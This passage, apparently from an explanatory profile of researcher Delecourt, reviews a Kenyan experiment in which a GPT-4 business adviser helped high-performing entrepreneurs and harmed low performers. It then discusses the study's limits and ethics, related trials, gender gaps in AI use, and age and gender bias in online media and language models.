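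The harm to low performers is more certain than the gain to high performers. Converted to percentages, the ranges in the table put the low performers' loss between about 3% and 13%, and the high performers' result between a 2% loss and a 30% gain. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.02 after correcting for the number of tests). That difference cannot come from weak businesses recovering and strong ones declining over time, because the researchers compared each group with similar owners who had no adviser.

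The findings depend somewhat on how the researchers measured performance. When they capped the highest values more strictly, the average effect fell from 0.05 to −0.01. The pattern was also weakest on a log-like scale, which gives less weight to large earners. The researchers consider that scale inappropriate because it exaggerates differences among owners who earned close to nothing. They also show that owners' results shifted across most of each group, so a few very successful owners cannot account for the whole pattern.

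The experiment was too small to detect a modest average benefit, so the average result does not show that AI advice is useless. The estimated range for all owners includes gains of roughly 10%, about what good training programs achieve, and the adviser cost only a few dollars per owner.

The experiment was also too small to reveal much about gender differences. The researchers had planned to compare men and women, and the February 2024 draft of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* cites Delecourt's childcare study as a reason. They found no significant difference in the adviser's effect (p = 0.24). But only about 200 of the owners were women, half of them in the control group, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference.

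### Why low performers might have done worse

The researchers have offered two explanations. In the February draft, they argued that low performers asked about harder problems. For example, a low performer might ask how to save a bankrupt shop, while a high performer might ask where to open a second shop. The evidence for this was weak (p = 0.10 when they compared owners).

By the later 2024 draft, they had dropped this explanation. They trained a model to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was a low or high performer, and it was right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. It did no better with the AI's answers. Low and high performers also sent similar numbers of messages.

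The researchers now think the two groups received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. The average owner got about two dozen suggestions, some generic and some specific to the business. About 53% of low performers with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described what they had changed, compared with 41% of low performers without it.

Discounts can easily do harm. Suppose a trader buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. A 10% discount cuts her profit on each item from 20 shillings to 10, so she has to sell twice as many to earn the same. Advertising also loses money if it brings in too few customers.

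High performers with the adviser made more distinctive changes. One began renting out gaming accessories at an internet café, and another found a new source of power for blackouts. As a group, they used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than high performers without the adviser. They were also much more likely to mention the AI, although only about one in ten did.

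This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently. The researchers call the text analysis exploratory. They noticed the pattern while reading owners' descriptions and then counted keywords in the same descriptions, so the count is not an independent test. They had pre-registered seven other possible mechanisms, including management practices and innovation, and none showed a clear effect. Owners also were not randomly assigned to follow particular advice, so the experiment cannot show that discounts or advertising caused the losses.

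The appendix also reports that 55% of high performers in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, which fits the explanation poorly. The adviser seems to have raised low performers only to about the rate that successful owners reached without it. Low performers may have chosen worse discounts or had thinner margins to begin with, but a keyword count can't show either. They may also have recognized better advice but lacked the money to act on it. According to the later draft, it is unclear whether low performers could learn to choose better or whether the problem lies deeper in their skills.

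### How far the result extends

Owners reported their own revenue and profit. The adviser sometimes recommended keeping better records, so its advice may have changed what owners reported as well as what they earned. Two months is also a short time to judge a new product or an advertising campaign, which may cost money before it brings any in.

The owners in the sample were young and much better educated than the vegetable sellers in Jaipur. Their average age was 26, and 53% had finished college. If the effects depend on judgment, they could be quite different among older owners with less education.

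Before the experiment, 38% of owners in the control group already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and they were free to continue. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a tailored adviser with regular reminders to use it, which may be smaller than the effect of giving AI to owners who don't use it.

GPT-4 is now a very old model, and a newer one would probably give bad advice less often. That should reduce the harm if bad advice was the cause, but it would help less if low performers lacked the money or skill to carry out good advice.

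The adviser's design may matter as much as the model. In *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, a comment from a project testing AI tools for small firms, Klinger (2024) compares the Kenyan adviser to a brainstorming engine, which leaves the owner to sort good ideas from bad. Klinger also reports that Otis had tried a different design on similar owners and got quite different results, but does not say what they were.

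### Was the experiment ethical?

The researchers write that the harm to low performers "gave us pause". Their main defense is that nobody knew beforehand whether the adviser or the guides would work better. They argue that testing the adviser on a few hundred owners was better than letting millions adopt a harmful tool or miss a useful one. A university ethics board had approved the study, and owners had agreed to take part and could stop using the adviser at any time.

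This is a good defense of starting the experiment. The freedom to stop is less reassuring, because it protects only owners who can tell that the advice is hurting them, and the researchers' explanation is that low performers were bad at judging advice. The ethics section does not mention telling these owners about the result or compensating them. Compensation would have been difficult, since the experiment shows that low performers lost on average but not which ones did.

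### Her public advice on using AI

Delecourt and her four co-authors presented the study to managers in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), an article for *MIT Sloan Management Review*. They argue that AI makes human judgment matter more on open-ended problems, and that organizations should check how a tool affects different groups instead of relying on the average. They suggest giving the AI more information about the user's business, warning users about tactics that destroy margins, and sending high-stakes decisions to a human adviser. For now, they expect most people to get more from AI on narrow tasks such as summarizing documents. The article does not discuss risks of AI beyond its unequal effects at work.

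The article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also makes stronger claims than the journal paper. It says AI "boosted" high performers' revenue and profit by 15%, while the journal paper says only that they may have benefited. It treats judgment as the established cause of the split. It also says that 80% of participants had never used generative AI, which cannot be right if 36% were using ChatGPT every week, as the appendix reports.

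### Newer trials with small firms

In a more recent experiment with 515 high-growth startups, *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Revenue gains were largest among the most successful firms, which resembles the Kenyan pattern. But the experiment tested examples of how to use AI, not access to an adviser, and a fast-growing startup has far more room to reorganize than a food stall.

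Two trials in East Africa are closer to the Kenyan experiment. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) describes a trial in Tanzania that randomly assigned 3,000 people to a voice-based AI assistant, recorded lessons, both or neither. People can call the assistant and speak to it in Kiswahili, so the trial may reach owners who would struggle with written advice. The researchers have not reported results. The trial may not settle whether such advice raises profits, because its main outcomes are borrowing, financial knowledge and confidence, and the researchers treat any effect on income as exploratory.

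The other trial, a pilot in Kenya that runs until January 2027, is for rural entrepreneurs and the farmers they serve. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a tool that combines AI advice with help coordinating services. The pilot cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the coordination, but the planned full trial will include a group that receives only advice.

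### Women's lower use of AI

Delecourt has also studied who uses AI. With Otis, Koning and Katelyn Cranney, she combined existing surveys with data on the users of popular AI platforms. In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) concluded that women use generative AI less than men in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. A later version by Otis, Cranney and colleagues covers 18 studies and more than 140,000 people. The difference is about 20%, according to eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*.

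Unequal access does not fully explain the gap. In two studies, one of them in Kenya, researchers offered men and women the same chance to use AI tools, and women still used them less. These comparisons do not show why, but women may have had less time to experiment, less confidence in their ability to use the tools, or less reason to think the tools would help.

Delecourt and her co-authors worry that if women use AI less, companies will train their systems on data that underrepresent women's needs, and the systems may then appeal to women even less. The concern is reasonable, though their data show only a difference in use and don't establish whether this cycle exists.

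Concern about AI's effects on society may partly explain why women use it less than men. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt*, analyzed British surveys from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. Stephany and Duszynski argue that using AI less can be a sensible response to real harms, not a lack of skill or confidence. Their evidence is correlational, and frequent users may worry less about AI because they are used to it.

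The Kenyan experiment is another reason not to assume that women would gain by using AI as much as men do, because low performers in it would have done better without the AI adviser. Whether women lose out by using AI less therefore depends on what they would use it for and how well it works for them.

The gender gap in AI use may have narrowed as AI has spread, but the surveys are too old to tell, because many of today's users started after most of the evidence was collected. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that the gap persisted among some 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and was concentrated in the occupations where AI is most useful. But those workers were interviewed in 2024, when only 12% of them used generative AI for their jobs. Henseke cites American surveys in which the share using it at work rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

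### Age and gender bias online

Delecourt has published two papers in *Nature* on bias in online material, some of which companies use to train AI. She wrote the first, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), with Douglas Guilbeault and four others. In the second, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan looked at gender and age together. They examined more than 1.3 million images from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb and Flickr, covering 3,435 social categories such as "doctor" and "friend", along with thousands of YouTube videos. Women consistently appeared younger than men.

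In a pre-registered experiment, the researchers then found that searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' biased beliefs about the ages of men and women in those jobs. It also strengthened their preference for hiring younger women and older men. This is causal evidence about beliefs and stated preferences, but people may choose differently when they hire a real employee.

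Nine language models also associated women with youth and men with age. To see whether this could matter at work, the researchers had ChatGPT write and rate résumés. The résumés it wrote presented women as younger and less experienced than men, and it gave higher ratings to older applicants, especially older men. A résumé that makes a woman look less experienced could therefore also lower her rating. The effect on hiring would depend on how employers use the ratings and whether applicants correct what ChatGPT writes.
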